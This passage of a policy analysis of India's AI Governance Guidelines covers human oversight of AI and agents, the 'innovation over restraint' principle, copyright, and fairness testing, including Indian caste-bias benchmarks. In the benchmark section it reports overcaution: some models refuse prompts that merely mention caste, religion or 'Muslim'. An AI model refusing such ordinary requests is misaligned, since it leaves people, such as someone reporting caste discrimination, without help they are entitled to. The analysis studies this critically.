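A trial with doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested the effect of bad advice more directly. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes it as a test of whether doctors with AI training are vulnerable to automation bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy assessed six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions with clinically significant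 mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it evidently did not make them immune to bad advice. That is a reason not to rely on short training programmes to make oversight work.

Studies that use paid online participants, who often have no stake in the task, may make human reviewers look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks that resembled their own work. Three of the nine also did, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

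Expertise gives only partial protection, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right, but under 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

The results suggest that human review is worth having, but that deployers should not assume it works. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing like any other, including when it happens, how well it works and how it fails. A bank could test its reviewers by adding known errors to their queue and recording how many they catch. The Guidelines neither recommend nor require such a test, although without one it is hard to see how a regulator could tell whether reviewers are providing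 effective oversight or just signing off.

### AI agents and long tasks

Agents make review harder because they give people more to check. A credit model produces one output for a person to review, while an agent that handles a company's invoices might open hundreds of files, write to suppliers and schedule payments before anyone looks at the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user must pursue her own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing their consequences, which is often more than she can manage.

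Showing a person every step an AI agent takes does not ensure that they will catch its mistakes. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people used a detailed list of actions, with summaries in between, to check the work of an agent that operates a computer. They missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and has a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake at each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is about 63%. A reviewer who checked every step and caught 40% of the mistakes, roughly the rate in the coding experiment, would still have about a 45% chance of missing at least one.

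The committee acknowledges that agents "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance", but for now its answer is still human review at critical decision points. That is more promising than approving every step, provided that someone identifies the right points. This is hard to do in advance because an agent chooses many of its own steps. One solution would be to define critical points by the type of action. For instance, an agent could read and draft freely but would need a person's approval to pay money, delete records or send a message outside the company. The reviewer would then have fewer decisions and more time for each.

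### Whether oversight is compulsory

The Guidelines recommend that India "require human oversight and other safeguards" against loss of control, especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure. The explainer uses the stronger word "mandating". In December 2025, Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment* reported that Jitin Prasada, a minister, had told Parliament that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". In July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that responsible AI governance must rest on "preserving human oversight", according to *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026).

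The practical parts of the Guidelines do not match this language. Part 4 advises developers and deployers to obey existing law, adopt voluntary measures, handle complaints, publish transparency reports and explore techno-legal tools. It never mentions human oversight, and neither does the action plan. Part 4 also tells regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements" unless they consider them necessary. A company could follow every item on the industry list and still run a high-risk system with no human review.

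The most plausible way to reconcile these passages is to read "require" as advice to sectoral regulators, who can impose duties that the committee cannot. The committee accepts that sensitive uses may need additional obligations, and the telecom regulator's oversight duties are an early example of what these could look like. But this reading leaves gaps where no sectoral regulator is responsible or the sector doesn't count as sensitive. The committee's examples of critical infrastructure are telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants. A company that uses AI to reject job applicants does not obviously belong on that list, and its applicants may never learn whether a person looked at their applications.

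## Innovation over Restraint: what happens when the principles conflict

The third sutra is the only one that ranks one good above another: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." MeitY (November 2025) took this sentence unchanged from the Reserve Bank of India committee's report. The text of the People First sutra doesn't specify what people should come before, although its name also sounds like a ranking.

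MeitY's drafting committee did change the text around the rule. The RBI committee wanted to encourage innovation that was "aligned with societal values". MeitY's committee dropped that phrase and made the spread of AI an aim of the principle. It added that governance frameworks should "actively encourage adoption", because AI can help India achieve national goals such as economic development and global competitiveness.

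The rule's two qualifications, "responsible" and "all other things being equal", are easy to miss. The sutra's name omits both, as do the "Key Takeaways" at the top of the official explainer of February 2026, which state that the Guidelines prioritise "innovation over restraint". The full sentence appears further down in the explainer.

Innovation over Restraint ranks innovation above cautionary restraint, but not above the other six sutras. Suppose a lender must choose between a very accurate credit model that nobody can explain and a slightly less accurate one that its loan officers understand. The sutra doesn't settle whether the lender may give up some of the clarity that Understandable by Design calls for.

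Neither committee ranks the seven sutras or offers a method for resolving conflicts between them. Both play down the main conflict. The RBI committee called innovation and risk mitigation "complementary forces", and MeitY's committee wrote of "two seemingly competing but in fact complementary interests". The two goals often are complementary, since banks are more likely to buy a well-tested product. But regulators usually protect fairness, safety or human control by restraining someone, so a rule against restraint indirectly affects the other sutras.

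### Tie-breaker or presumption

"All other things being equal" could make the rule a tie-breaker that applies only when the expected benefits and harms of going ahead balance. It could also make the rule a presumption in favour of innovation, so that whoever wants restraint has to prove the case for it.

Take a hospital that could deploy an AI triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency. The tool has worked well in other hospitals, but nobody has tested it on local patients. The hospital can deploy it now or spend six months testing it first. Suppose that over those six months the tool would save 20 lives if it worked as well as it did elsewhere, and cost 30 if it misjudged local patients. If *p* is the probability that it works, the expected number of lives saved by deploying now is

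20*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 30.

When *p* is 60%, the two options are equal and the tie-breaker favours deployment. The sutra matters as a tie-breaker only when the options are too close to separate. Regardless of the sutra, the hospital should deploy at 70%, because it can expect to save five lives, and wait at 50%, because it can expect to lose five by deploying.

The presumption matters much more. A doctor who wanted to delay the tool would have to show that *p* was below 60%, but the best evidence would come from the six months of testing she was asking for. The less the hospital knows about how the tool performs on its own patients, the harder it is to justify waiting.

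The precautionary principle favours restraint. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is compatible with the tie-breaker, which already weights uncertain harms by their probability. Stronger versions conflict with it because they require whoever introduces a technology to show that it is safe.

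| Rule | Who has to prove what | What the hospital does if nobody can estimate *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | Neither side has a special burden | The rule gives no answer until someone makes an estimate |
| Presumption for innovation | Whoever wants a delay must show that deployment would probably do more harm than good | Deploys now |
| Strong precautionary principle | The hospital must show that the tool is safe | Tests for six months |

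The strong precautionary principle can also do serious harm. If the tool works, 20 people whom it would have saved die during the test. Their families will probably never know that the tool could have saved them, whereas the family of a patient whom the tool misjudged might sue. Officials and hospital managers therefore have reasons to be too cautious, and a presumption in favour of innovation could correct for that.

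The word "responsible" complicates both readings. The committee does not define it, beyond saying that innovation should aim to maximise benefit while reducing potential harm. One could argue that responsible innovation includes local testing, so the sutra would never support deploying an untested triage tool. But if every disputed safeguard counts as part of being responsible, there is no restraint left for innovation to take priority over.

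### The advice to regulators

Part 4 of the Guidelines, the practical guidance, never mentions the third sutra, but its advice to regulators fits the presumption better than the tie-breaker. Three points bear on the choice:

- Regulators should give priority to risks that involve "real and present harm" or that threaten people's lives, livelihoods or well-being.
- They should avoid mandatory approvals, licensing conditions and similar requirements "unless deemed necessary".
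- They should choose the least burdensome instrument that achieves their objective, whether that is an industry code, a technical standard, an advisory or a binding rule.

The second point comes closest to a burden of proof, because a regulator needs a reason to require a licence but not to leave AI alone. The committee doesn't specify how strong the reason must be or who can challenge it, so a regulator could meet the burden by declaring a licence necessary.

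The other two points leave room for caution. A threat to life counts even if nobody has yet been harmed, so the triage tool would be a priority. The least burdensome instrument must still achieve the objective, so a voluntary code on testing would not qualify as a less burdensome alternative to a binding rule if hospitals ignored it.

The committee also accepts that high-risk applications in fields such as health and finance may need additional safeguards. The presumption therefore seems strongest for low-risk uses. The RBI committee similarly recommended "a more tolerant approach to compliance for low-risk AI solutions".

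### Sandboxes and the price of legal immunity

Besides full deployment and delay, a third option is a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tries a product on a limited scale under relaxed rules. The hospital might use the triage tool in one emergency department for three months, with a nurse confirming every ranking. Patients there would get some of the benefit while the hospital gathered the local evidence it lacked.

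The committee recommends sandboxes that offer firms "reasonable legal immunities", but firms would have to publish details of what they tested, which guardrails they applied and what risks they observed. This is a sensible bargain because the firm gets protection from some legal consequences, and other hospitals, regulators and patients learn from the trial even if the product fails. Without the duty to publish, a firm could keep the immunity and hide a bad result.

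The explainer mentions testing "in controlled environments" but omits the immunity and the evidence that firms must publish in return. The action plan includes pilots "in high-risk domains" in the medium term. Those domains are the right place to start, because the case for testing before wide release is strongest there.

The committee does not specify which laws a firm could be immune from, who would check the published results, or whether a patient harmed by the tool during a trial could claim compensation. In its general discussion of liability, the RBI committee wanted supervisors to be lenient about a first failure by a firm that had followed the prescribed safeguards, but it insisted that the firm still pay for customers' losses. A sandbox could likewise give firms immunity from penalties but not from claims by the people they harm.

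The RBI report also proposes an "AI Innovation Sandbox", which would give banks, lenders and financial technology firms computing power, data and models to build and test products before release, "without any regulatory relaxations". It differs from the existing financial sandboxes, which allow live trials with real customers and relax some rules. A firm could use the AI sandbox to test whether a fraud detector works on historical data, and a financial sandbox to see how customers react when the detector blocks their payments.

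At the launch of the Guidelines, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, presented sandboxes as part of a framework whose guiding principle was "Do No Harm", according to the Press Information Bureau. That phrase was in the January 2025 draft's principles but is not one of the seven sutras. Taken literally, it is much stricter than Innovation over Restraint, which calls only for innovators to aim to reduce potential harm. For example, a triage tool that saved 20 patients and killed one would satisfy Innovation over Restraint more easily than "Do No Harm".

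### The permission rule of March 2024

MeitY tried restraint on 1 March 2024, twenty months before it issued the Guidelines, when it sent online platforms and other intermediaries an advisory on AI. LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India* (2024) quotes the central demand, that platforms get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) notes that the advisory also called on platforms to guard against bias. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* places it in a series that began in December 2023 with an advisory on misinformation and deepfakes, and adds that such advisories are not binding rules under Indian law.

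Founders of technology companies objected. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024). On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that did not require permission. Platforms now only had to label unreliable models and tell users about their faults, for example in a pop-up, according to Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*. But the new advisory also widened the range of unlawful content that platforms had to deal with.

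The episode came well before the sutras, so it can't show how officials apply them, but it is a good test of what the sutras imply. Prior permission is the kind of requirement that Part 4 now tells regulators to avoid unless necessary, and a label is less burdensome. The permission rule was also badly designed for its purpose. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so the rule could have covered nearly all of them, and officials would have had to decide which ones were reliable enough.

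On the tie-breaker reading, however, labels are preferable to a permission requirement only if they protect people about as well, or if the extra protection from requiring permission isn't worth the delay. A label helps a user who would otherwise believe a chatbot's invented legal advice, but it does little for someone whose face another user puts into a fake video. Accounts of the withdrawal describe criticism from industry, not a comparison of these harms. The outcome therefore looks more like the result of a presumption against restraint, in which the government had proposed a restraint and could not defend it.

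Observers disagree on what the reversal shows about Indian policy. Nachiappan sees it as a sign of the government's "nimbleness and agility". Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, draws the opposite lesson, that rules a single ministry issues without a vote in Parliament are "just as easy to reverse". Both could be right. Quick reversal is useful when a rule is bad, but companies that expect a ministry to reverse its rules within two weeks have less reason to comply with good ones.

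### Copyright and AI training

Copyright is a harder test because restraint here protects an existing legal right. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it under copyright. Section 52 of India's Copyright Act allows "fair dealing" with a work for certain purposes, such as private use and research. MeitY's committee read these exceptions as limited to non-commercial use and concluded that they may not cover much of modern AI training.

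One remedy is an exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy and analyse large numbers of works without asking each owner. The committee noted that the EU, Japan, Singapore and the UK have adopted versions of this. It suggested that India consider "a balanced approach" that allows text and data mining while protecting copyright holders. It left the details to another committee, set up in April 2025 by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is in charge of copyright.

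Most of the technology companies that DPIIT's committee consulted wanted a blanket exception, according to its working paper, *One nation one license one payment* (2025). But the paper, published on 8 December 2025, rejected an exception for commercial text and data mining, as LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports. It proposed a mandatory blanket licence instead. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse, but developers would have to pay royalties set under the law.

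Letting companies train on newspaper articles without permission, but requiring them to pay royalties, is a better answer than either side of the usual argument. Innovation would prevail over restraint in the sense that a newspaper could not stop the training. The sutra ranks innovation above restraint, but it does not settle who should pay for the innovation. High royalties could still slow development, especially for small developers.

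The Delhi High Court then took a third position. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training the models behind ChatGPT on its articles. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to issue a temporary order against OpenAI while the case continues. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the judge provisionally found the training to be fair dealing under the existing Act, a question DPIIT's paper had left open. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the case as the first in which an Indian court considered whether such training infringes copyright.

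The judge's reasons resemble the third sutra. He thought developers could not afford to build a language model if they needed licences from many sources, and that an order against OpenAI would be "detrimental to the growth of AI" in India. He also considered the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them for free. His cost argument is less persuasive against DPIIT's proposal, which would replace many negotiations with one licence.

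The ruling is weaker support for an innovation-first policy than it may appear. Ordinary court procedure requires a party seeking a temporary order to justify it, so the burden was on ANI whatever the Guidelines recommend. The finding is also provisional and based on the facts of ANI's case. It does not rule out a duty to obtain licences in other cases. ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law recognises "fair dealing" rather than the more open-ended "fair use" of American law. In September 2026 the court asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

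DPIIT's committee has still not produced its second paper, on who owns AI-generated work and who is liable when it infringes copyright. The government had promised it by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not yet prepared it. For now, developers can train without a blanket licence, and authors do not receive the proposed royalties. In practice, the delay has the same effect as a presumption for innovation, though nobody has decided to adopt one.

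### Who bears the risk while the evidence comes in

Critics of an innovation-first rule point out that harm is often hard to prove early. If the rule presumes in favour of innovation, gaps in the evidence favour the deployer. A hiring model that rejects too many women may look normal until someone compares thousands of its decisions, and each applicant sees only her own. MeitY's committee wants India's risk framework to rest on "empirical evidence of harm", partly from a national database of AI incidents. But under the action plan, the database would not operate until the medium term, and reporting would be voluntary.

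Pattanaik's example is Samagra Vedika, a system that the state of Telangana used to check eligibility for welfare. It wrongly matched a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name, and her family lost its subsidised rice. Thousands of families lost benefits and had to prove they were poor enough to qualify before getting them back. The system predates the Guidelines, but it shows how the burden of proof can fall on people with little money and no access to the data.

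The case also shows that benefits and risks can fall on different people. A state saves money when it removes ineligible households from its lists, but an eligible household removed by mistake may go hungry. Policymakers who look only at "overall benefit", which the sutra aims to maximise, could miss this. For example, if the triage tool saved 20 patients who spoke the state's main language but caused the deaths of 12 who spoke another by misreading their symptoms, eight more people would survive overall.

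A defender of the sutra could reply that the ranking rule does not apply in that case, because the tool violates Fairness and Equity and so other things are not equal. This is the most natural reading of the text, and regulators should adopt it. It protects the minority from an automatic preference for deployment, but someone must still weigh 20 lives against 12 without guidance from the sutras.

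Sometimes the people who would benefit most also bear most of the risk. The RBI committee wanted regulators to ease compliance for AI models that make small loans, for instance under ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees), to people whom banks have not served before. Heavy validation requirements could make these loans too unprofitable to offer, but lighter ones could leave the poorest borrowers with the least-tested models. The committee tried to limit that risk by keeping basic safeguards, including protection against predatory lending and decisions clear enough to reveal discrimination. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how much validation regulators waive.

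India's AI Governance Guidelines are also more cautious in places than the name of the sutra suggests. They recommend reviewing the law against prenatal sex selection, because people could misuse AI models that read medical scans to find out the sex of a foetus. They recommend this without waiting for evidence that such misuse is happening. Precaution makes most sense when the harm would be grave and irreversible, as it would be here.

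Replying for the government, minister Jitin Prasada assured Parliament that the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI. The official Press Information Bureau release describes their approach as risk-based and proportional, but adds that they rely on existing laws and do not create independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies.

So the restrictions on high-risk AI are mostly the ones that India had before. These can work where a regulator is active, as in banking, but they do little for the families in Telangana because, as Pattanaik writes, no law required an official to look at their cases again. The Guidelines also leave "high-risk" undefined until India has its own risk classification, which makes the assurance hard to test. By July 2026, the IT secretary was saying that it was probably time to consider a separate AI law.

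Until then, regulators could choose between the two readings based on how bad a mistake would be and how easily someone could undo it. A presumption in favor of innovation suits a tool that sorts a bank's internal email, because an employee can move a misplaced message. If a system can cut off a family's food, the deployer should have to show that it works before anyone relies on it.

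## Fairness and Equity: which outcomes count as fair

Under the fourth sutra, Fairness and Equity, AI systems should produce outcomes that are "fair, unbiased, and do not discriminate against anyone" (MeitY, November 2025). A further aim is for India to use AI to promote inclusive development.

The glossary of the India AI Governance Guidelines defines the main terms:

- **Fairness:** "Ensuring AI decisions are free from harmful bias or discrimination"
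- **Equity:** "Fair treatment of individuals"
- **Bias:** a systematic difference in the treatment of some people, groups or objects compared with others
- **Model bias:** systematic errors that come from wrong assumptions in building a model

These definitions do little to settle which outcomes are fair. By the glossary's definition of bias, a bank that charges more to people who have defaulted before is biased, because it treats them systematically differently. Hardly anyone would object to that, so the drafting committee can't have meant "unbiased" literally. The word "harmful" has to separate acceptable differences from unacceptable ones, but the glossary doesn't define harm. Equity is defined as fair treatment, which again depends on what counts as fair. Elsewhere, "equity" often means giving more help to people who start with less, but that idea enters this sutra only through the aim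 of inclusion.

The February 2026 explainer rewords the principle to stress discrimination "particularly against marginalised communities", which could matter for a scheme that helps a disadvantaged group. If a bank lowered its credit threshold for Dalit borrowers, who belong to the castes at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy, a rejected applicant from another caste could appeal to the word "anyone" in the guidelines. The bank could defend its scheme better with the explainer's wording. The explainer also adds "unequal outcomes" to the risks that India should reduce, but doesn't specify how unequal they may be.

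A developer or company can meet the fairness duty without advancing the aim of inclusion. Suppose a voice assistant for farmers understands 95% of questions in Hindi and 80% in Konkani, a language of India's west coast. The developer could end the disparity by withdrawing the Konkani version, but Konkani speakers would then have no assistant in their language. The aim of inclusion favours keeping the weaker version and improving it. Similarly, a bank that lends only in large cities could treat every applicant alike and still exclude most of the country.

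Many of the committee's infrastructure proposals seem to serve this sutra's aim, although the committee doesn't link them to it by name. It observes that rural areas lag behind cities in adopting AI. The proposals would widen access, but they wouldn't show whether a particular system treats people fairly.

### A loan example

Testing a system for fairness requires choosing a measure, and the Guidelines don't name one. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on loans for two groups of 100 applicants. "Good borrowers" are those who would repay.

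| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers | 60 | 30 |
| Applicants approved | 60 | 30 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 54 | 27 |
| **Approval rate** | 60% | 30% |
| **Good borrowers approved** | 90% | 90% |
| **Approvals repaid** | 90% | 90% |
| **Bad borrowers approved** | 15% | 4% |

Both the bank and an applicant from Group B could cite the sutra. The bank could point out that good borrowers have the same chance of a loan in either group, and that approvals are equally reliable in both. In the applicant's favor, Group B gets half as many loans as Group A, and the bank is more than three times as likely to lend to a bad borrower from Group A as to one from Group B.

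A better model would not remove the conflict. Let *r* be the share of applicants who would repay, *t* the share of good borrowers approved, *a* the approval rate and *v* the share of approvals repaid. There are two ways to calculate the share of applicants who get a loan and repay it, and they must agree:

*a* × *v* = *r* × *t*, so *a* = *r* × *t* ÷ *v*.

If *t* and *v* are the same in both groups, the approval rates must have the same ratio as the repayment rates, which is two to one here. Even a model that never made a mistake would approve 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B. All the measures can be equal at once only if the two groups repay at the same rate, except in odd cases such as a bank that approves nobody.

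If equal approval rates required the bank to approve 45 people from each group, it would have to refuse 15 good borrowers in Group A and lend to 15 people in Group B who would default, even if its predictions were perfect. A default harms the borrower as well as the bank. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) gives a clearer case against equal rates. Women get breast cancer far more often than men, so a diagnostic tool should not find it equally often in both.

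Still, the difference in repayment rates may itself result from discrimination. Group B may default more because lenders have charged it higher interest, or because employers discriminate against it. Even a model that predicts repayment perfectly would then carry the effects of that discrimination into new lending decisions. The bank also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't be sure that it approves 90% of good borrowers in each group.

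The committee was probably right not to write a single fairness measure into a principle that covers every sector. But someone has to choose a measure for each use, preferably before testing begins. Otherwise, a deployer can run several tests and publish only one that it passes.

### The telecom department's fairness standard

India already has a procedure for choosing which outcomes count as fair in TEC 57050:2023, a voluntary fairness standard from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications. According to OpenGov Asia, governments, businesses and non-profit organisations can use the standard for self-assessment or an independent audit.

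Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe its three steps:

1. **Assess the risk of bias.** A questionnaire about the data, the model and its use sorts the system into high, medium or low risk.
2. **Choose measures and thresholds.** The assessor picks the fairness measures that suit the use and decides how large a gap is acceptable.
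3. **Test the system.** The assessor compares results across groups, such as men and women, under various scenarios.

The standard then condenses the results into two numbers defined in the 2022 paper. The Bias Index covers one protected attribute, such as gender or caste. It takes the distance of each measure from its ideal value, squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root. The Fairness Score covers the whole system. It combines the Bias Indexes in the same way and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfectly fair system scores 1. The 2022 paper suggests treating a score of 0.9 or more as fair.

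The paper's five measures can be applied to the loan example, assuming that the bank trained its model on records with the same repayment rates:

| Measure | What it compares between groups | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Gap in repayment rates in the training data | 0.30 |
| Disparate impact | Ratio of those rates | 0.50 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Gap in the share of good borrowers approved | 0 |
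| Equal mis-opportunity difference | Gap in the share of bad borrowers approved | 0.11 |
| Average odds difference | Average of the previous two gaps | 0.05 |

The Bias Index is about 0.27, so the Fairness Score is 0.73 and the bank fails. But the first two measures require the training data, which developers may refuse to share. If they refuse, the 2022 procedure allows the auditor to skip those measures, as long as the auditor notes this on the certificate. With only the last three measures, the same bank scores 0.93 and passes, so a developer can get a better score by withholding its data.

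Averaging can also hide a problem. In the 2022 paper's test on a German credit dataset, the score rose from 0.896 to 0.914, just over the threshold, after the training records were balanced by sex, but the gaps between men and women in both error rates grew. Adding attributes can also mask bias in one of them, since a system with a Bias Index of 0.2 for caste and zero for four other attributes would score 0.91. Anyone who relies on the standard should therefore read the separate measures as well as the final score.

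The researchers recognise that the choice of groups can be manipulated, and ask who should decide which attributes to protect. Privacy is also a difficulty, because an auditor can't compare castes or religions without knowing who belongs to which, and many private firms don't record either.

Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, built an open-source tool that takes users through the three steps and produces a report for certification. They tested it on American data about reoffending, with race and sex as the protected attributes, so the trial can't show how well the tool handles caste. The results are also puzzling, because they describe the model they trained to be fair as the closest to parity, but it showed larger gaps than their "racial bias" model on all five measures in their table. The tool needs a better trial before a regulator relies on it.

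Avinash Agarwal, an official in the telecom department, co-wrote all three papers and sat on MeitY's drafting committee. His membership may help explain why the Guidelines cite the standard, and is a reason to want evaluations by people who didn't design it. A second standard is in preparation. In September 2025 the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) invited comments on a draft identical to a 2021 international document that lists types of bias and ways to assess them.

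The TEC standard has a larger gap because it focuses on data in tables and on models that learn from labelled examples, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". A recruiter's use of a chatbot to rank job applications is outside its main scope. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues proposed extending the standard to images, text and large language models.

### Testing language models for caste and religious bias

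Developers need Indian test data to check such a chatbot. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a widely used American test, covers race, gender, religion and six other categories, but not caste. The committee calls for reliable and representative "evaluation datasets" and plans common fairness standards for the medium term.

BBQ asks a model about two people without giving it enough information to answer. For example, a question might mention a Brahmin, from the top of the caste hierarchy, and a Dalit, and ask which failed an exam. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the Dalit is relying on a stereotype.

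*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on two versions of its questions. One version stated each person's group, while the other gave only a clue, such as that a person wears a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. A bias score of 0 meant no stereotyping, and 1 meant that the model always chose the stereotype.

Among the eight models with openly available weights, the average score rose from 0.05 when questions named the group to 0.31 when they only gave clues to it. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, declined to answer when the question used the word "Muslim" or the name Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about "a person who prays five times a day". Developers seem to have taught these models to be careful with labels without removing the associations behind them.

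Caste was the worst category, with an average of 0.60, against 0.43 for economic status and 0.11 for religion. The researchers then added a request for fairness and five worked examples to the prompt. This cut the average across all categories to 0.06, but caste was still at 0.23. Even without these additions, two inexpensive commercial models did better on caste, with scores of 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

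The study used only ten annotators in India to check the caste clues, and it did not test the most capable commercial models. It still bears directly on hiring, because a CV seldom states a person's caste but often contains clues to it, such as a surname or a home village. Deleting the caste field from an application form would therefore do little to hide an applicant's caste.

Not every test finds the most bias on caste. *IndiCASA* (2025) found consistently high bias against disabled people, a category that Vedula and colleagues did not include. On its scale, where higher is worse, the small model Phi-3.5-mini scored 35 for disability and 33 for caste, while Gemma-3 1B scored 17 for caste. Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion. Refusal avoids a stereotype, but it would also frustrate someone asking how to report caste discrimination.

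Scores in Indian languages are harder to interpret. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five models in English and Konkani on stereotypes about groups in the state of Goa, using pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model with no preference would choose the stereotyped sentence about half the time. In English, all five leaned towards caste stereotypes, with scores from 53.5% to 67.3%, and three of the results were statistically significant. In Konkani, one model built for Indian languages scored 51.5% and two others scored about 44%.

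The models may look fair in Konkani simply because they don't know the local words. Konkani speakers call Brahmins *Bamon*, for instance. A model that doesn't recognise a caste name can't stereotype that caste, and will probably also give worse answers about everything else. *Lost in Translation* (2026) cautions against using such scores to call a model fair or unfair in a given language, or to choose a model for deployment. Only the Hindi version of its 21 questions on caste, tribal affiliation and labour migration had been checked by a native speaker.

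*Inspect India Evals* (2026), a test suite with MeitY's name on it, comes closest to what the committee asked for. It covers social bias, including caste, region and religion, as well as factual knowledge in 15 Indian languages and English. It is still a pilot, and each of five models answered only five questions on social bias. The best model got all five right and the two worst got two each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One model got none of its English knowledge questions right but 60% of those in Gujarati, which probably reflects the small size of the test more than the model's ability.

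The suite also produces an "India Fairness Index". Social bias makes up only a quarter of the index, and the rest covers factual accuracy, refusal of harmful requests and safe answers about public digital services. A model's index could therefore rise because it answers more chemistry questions correctly, even if it is no less biased. Once there are enough bias results, regulators should use them separately from the index.

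All these tests measure how models answer quiz questions. A stereotyped answer is a warning, but it doesn't show how often a recruitment tool built on the model would reject a qualified Dalit applicant. An employer could test this by giving the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in clues to caste and comparing the results.

### Which job applicants the law protects

If the tool did reject her, the sutra would give her no claim in court, and she would have to rely on existing law. The Guidelines list four statutes that could apply to discrimination by AI recruitment tools:

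- the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016
- the Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019
- the Code on Wages, 2019, which deals with gender discrimination in pay and recruitment
- the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989, which protects Dalits and tribal communities

None of the four laws on the committee's list is a law against discrimination by religion, region, language or age. The last one also leaves out people from other disadvantaged castes. No law on the list was made for a Muslim engineer or a 55-year-old accountant whom a private company's software marks down. The Constitution forbids religious and caste discrimination in government jobs, but India has no general law that forbids private employers from discriminating in these ways. The committee calls its list illustrative, so other statutes may help in particular cases.

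Even the people on the list may struggle to challenge a hiring tool. The 1989 Act is a criminal law written for offences that people commit against members of these communities, so it is a poor fit for a model that learned a pattern from old hiring records without anyone intending it. An applicant would also need evidence of how the tool treated other people.

The committee's example of bias is an employer who uses "inaccurate data" to make a decision about someone's job. Correcting the data would solve that case, but a model can also discriminate with accurate data, which is harder to fix. If a company has hired few women, its records will correctly show that, and a model trained on them may learn to prefer men.

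The sutra is broader than these laws because it protects "anyone". The committee recommends a general review of legal gaps, but it examines only liability, data protection, content authentication and copyright in detail. It should also examine the gap in discrimination law in detail.

### Samagra Vedika and fairness by the state

A widow in Telangana lost her family's subsidised rice because the state's welfare system, Samagra Vedika, used inaccurate data. According to Pattanaik, officials accepted a false match, and nobody explained the decision to her.

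It isn't obvious that this was discrimination, because the account doesn't show that the system made more mistakes about one religion or caste than another. Suppose it had wrongly cut off 2% of eligible Hindu families and 2% of eligible Muslim families. Comparing those error rates would show no bias, yet out of a million eligible families, 20,000 would have lost their food. Measures that compare groups can miss a system that is equally bad for everyone it is used on, and this one was used on people who had claimed to be poor.

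The sutra covers the case better than the measures do, because it also calls for reducing "risks of exclusion". If it had existed and Telangana had followed it, the state would have had to test the system before cutting anyone off. Officials could have visited a random sample of the flagged households and counted how many were eligible. They should also have compared the results across communities, since a system that matches names may do worse where many people share a name or spell it in several ways.

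They would also have needed to decide which error was worse. The state loses some rice if the system wrongly keeps a car owner on the list, but a poor family may go hungry if it is wrongly removed. A fair threshold for rations should therefore tolerate wrongly keeping many car owners to avoid wrongly removing one poor family. A bank could reasonably set quite a different threshold for loans.

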